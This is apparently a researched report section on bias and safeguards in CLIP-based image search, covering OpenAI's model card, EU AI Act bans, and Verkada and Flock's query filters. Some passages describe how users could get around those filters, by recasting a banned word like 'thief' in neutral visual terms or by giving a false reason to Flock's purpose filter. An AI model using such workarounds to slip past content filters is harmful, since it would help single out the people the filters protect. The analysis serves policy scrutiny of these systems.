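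OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists every deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope. OpenAI excludes surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performs, because it considers the norms and checks for testing such systems inadequate. It also advises against image search, even in a constrained setting, unless the model has first been tested thoroughly on the relevant kind of pictures with a fixed list of classes. OpenAI says this testing is needed because CLIP's performance varies so much with the choice of classes. A search box that accepts any text has no fixed list, so it cannot meet this condition.

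The main weakness of this approach is that the developer cannot enforce it after publishing the model. According to Roboflow's *CLIP*, OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, so the exclusions are only advice. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, one version of CLIP had more than 6.4 million downloads in a month, though many were probably automatic. The model card also does not cover OpenCLIP, whose models other developers trained. A company that kept its model on its own servers could refuse some queries, but it could not test everything that people might type.

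### Should users test their own classes?

The alternative is to let users choose the classes and teach them class design. Users know whether their pictures show wildlife or people, whether any of the people are children, and what will happen to someone who gets a label. A trained user could add "child" and "person" where they fit, word all the classes consistently, and test the list on sample pictures before relying on it.

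Some companies already teach their customers how to word a query. Verkada's *AI-Powered Search User Guide* (2025) advises customers searching footage from the company's security cameras to name a person or vehicle and then a visible detail or action. It warns that "stealing" may give less accurate results than "holding", because the model learned from still images. For preventing theft, one of its suggestions is "person carrying large shopping bag", which is a better query than "shoplifter" because an employee can check whether the person has a bag. The advice on wording covers accuracy but not differences between groups.

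Few users could test for such differences properly. Suppose a query wrongly matches 12% of one group and 8% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a user needs roughly this many pictures from each group:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.12\times0.88+0.08\times0.92\big)}{(0.12-0.08)^2}\approx 880$$

The pictures also need labels for perceived race or gender, and the user has to repeat the test for each new query. A shop that collected and labelled photos of its customers' faces for this test would create a privacy problem.

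Users also have less reason to be careful than the people in the pictures would like, because false matches harm someone else. Verkada (2024) explains that its search favours recall (the share of true matches it finds) over precision (the share of results that are true matches), and leaves customers to filter out the false matches. A few wrong results do little harm when a customer is looking for a delivery van.

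The cost is higher when the query is an accusation. Imagine 1,000 customers, half of them from group A and half from group B, with five thieves in each group. A search for "thief" finds nine of the ten thieves, but also matches 8% of the honest customers in group A (about 40 people) and 2% of those in group B (about 10). The precision is

$$\frac{9}{9+40+10}\approx 15\%$$

The two groups steal equally often, but 40 of the 50 honest people in the results are from group A. A guard who sees only the results may conclude that group A steals more.

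### Should some classes be unavailable?

The argument for refusing classes such as "criminal" altogether is that they cannot be tested. Testing a class requires pictures with known right answers. An employee can confirm from a picture that someone is holding a handbag, but nobody can confirm from a face that the person is a criminal. A model that has to choose such a label can only use features such as skin colour, clothing, expression or lighting. Better class design does not solve this, because the accusations would still be baseless even if the list of classes treated all groups equally.

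A correlation between facial appearance and criminal convictions in a collection of photographs would not show that any particular person had committed a crime. The correlation could come from whom the police arrest or how they take the pictures.

A more serious objection to banning a word is that it can have harmless uses. A picture editor who searches film stills for "thief" wants actors playing thieves, and researchers who test CLIP for denigration have to type demeaning words. A ban would stop both, but a shop could get around it by replacing "thief" with "young man in a hoodie looking over his shoulder". That description contains only visible details, but the shop could use it to single out the same people.

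A list of forbidden words is therefore not enough without some control over the purpose of the search. Refusing a class is easiest to justify in a product built for one purpose. For example, users searching a shop's camera footage have little legitimate reason to look for people who look like criminals.

### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act restricts some of these purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that sort individuals by using biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, or trade union membership. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a social media platform that infers people's sexual orientation from their photos to show them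 personalised advertisements. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual global turnover (Pingen, 2025).

The article applies to selling such a system, putting it into service for this specific purpose, and using it. CLIP can sort faces by race, but a developer who supplies it as a general model may not be supplying it for that purpose. The person who types "Black" and "White" as classes could therefore be the one breaking the law.

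The ban has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Researchers who sort photographs by perceived race to audit a model could probably rely on the first exception, and police who search camera footage could probably rely on the second. A search for religious clothing may also fall outside the ban, because clothes are not biometric data.

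Article 5(1)(g) does not prohibit sorting faces into "honest" and "dishonest", because gender, age and character are not on its list of traits. A separate prohibition covers AI that infers criminal risk solely through profiling, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It might apply if a shop used a "shoplifter" search to predict who will steal, but probably not if the shop was looking for someone an employee had already seen taking goods. The interpretations of these rules in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding.

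### Which searches Verkada blocks

Verkada's customers include shops, factories, schools and hospitals. Its search uses an OpenCLIP model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on more than 2 billion image-text pairs. The software adds phrases such as "a photo of" to the customer's query and shows only pictures that score above a cut-off, which it sets separately for each query.

Customers can also turn a query into a permanent alert and adjust how close a match must be, so they choose both the words and how many false matches to accept. In one example in the user guide, an alert for a delivery person without a safety vest would produce an estimated 8 notifications a day at the strict setting and 261 at the broad one.

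Verkada's *AI-Powered Search Moderation Policy and FAQ* lists prohibited searches, including those based on race, ethnicity, nationality, religious beliefs, educational qualifications, the names of public figures, subjective descriptions such as "attractive", and slurs that equate people with animals. The software rejects queries that contain banned words or phrases, and also checks queries with an OpenAI moderation service. Users can still search by gender, and Verkada advertises "gender appearance" as a search filter.

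The table applies the wording of Article 5(1)(g) and Verkada's list to a few descriptions. Some entries are uncertain because neither text mentions the exact case.

| Description of a person | EU ban on biometric categorisation | Verkada's list |
|---|---|---|
| "Black man" | Applies, apart from the exceptions | Prohibited |
| "gay man" | Applies, apart from the exceptions | Not mentioned; may count as "inferred content" |
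| "attractive woman" | Does not apply | "Attractive" prohibited, "woman" allowed |
| "criminal" | Does not apply; the ban on predicting crime might | Not mentioned; may count as subjective or inferred |
| "person holding a handbag" | Does not apply | Allowed |

Blocking words prevents some of the most demeaning searches, but it does not change the model's associations, which can still affect the searches that remain. Verkada suggests the query "people fighting or arguing with each other". If the model associates fighting with Black men, the results could include too many pictures of Black men who are only talking, even though the query doesn't mention race. Verkada warns that results may be "inaccurate, inappropriate or offensive". Its moderation policy gives no error rates by race, gender or age, and there appears to be no public test of the product that reports them.

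### Police searches with Flock

Flock Safety sells licence-plate readers and video cameras to police and businesses in the United States. Its customers can use *Flock FreeForm* to search video for descriptions such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and get an alert when a likely match appears. The company does not name the underlying model on its product page, so findings about CLIP may not apply to it. The page also has no figures for accuracy or bias.

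Thomas (2026) explains in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, a post on the company's blog, that searches for slurs and people's names return no results. Searches that might touch on freedom of speech, religion or assembly produce a warning, and go to a superior for review if the officer continues. But Thomas describes a demonstration in which the software blocked "Star of David" outright and allowed "cowboy hat", so it is unclear which searches an officer can continue with.

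404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported in July 2026 that police had used Flock to search for people at least hundreds of times, sometimes mentioning race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes one search for a "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair", and contrasts it with Flock's denial that anyone can search by race. Later that year, TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* described blocks on terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. Flock may have tightened its filter in the meantime, or the filter may allow "white" because the word also describes cars and shirts. The quoted query does not show whether the search returned any pictures.

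Before using the software, officers must accept a statement that begins "You are responsible for your searches". Flock records the queries so that others can check them. Administrators at Verkada's customers can review a similar record, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search*.

Keeping a record of what users type prevents misuse only if someone reads it. EFF, a digital rights organisation, analysed logs from Flock's licence-plate network and found hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 that used "roma" or a slur for Roma people, many without any mention of a suspected crime. The searches ran through the systems of thousands of police departments, and apparently none flagged them. This is evidence that police departments may not check what their officers type, though the searches were for number plates and so are not evidence about bias in an image model.

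Flock has another filter for number-plate searches, based on the reason an officer gives. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) describes how the filter blocks searches connected with immigration enforcement or reproductive care where the law or the local agency forbids them. An officer could get around it by giving a different reason. Flock states that it does not log the prohibited queries, so reviewers would have no record of officers who tried a forbidden search and then reworded it.
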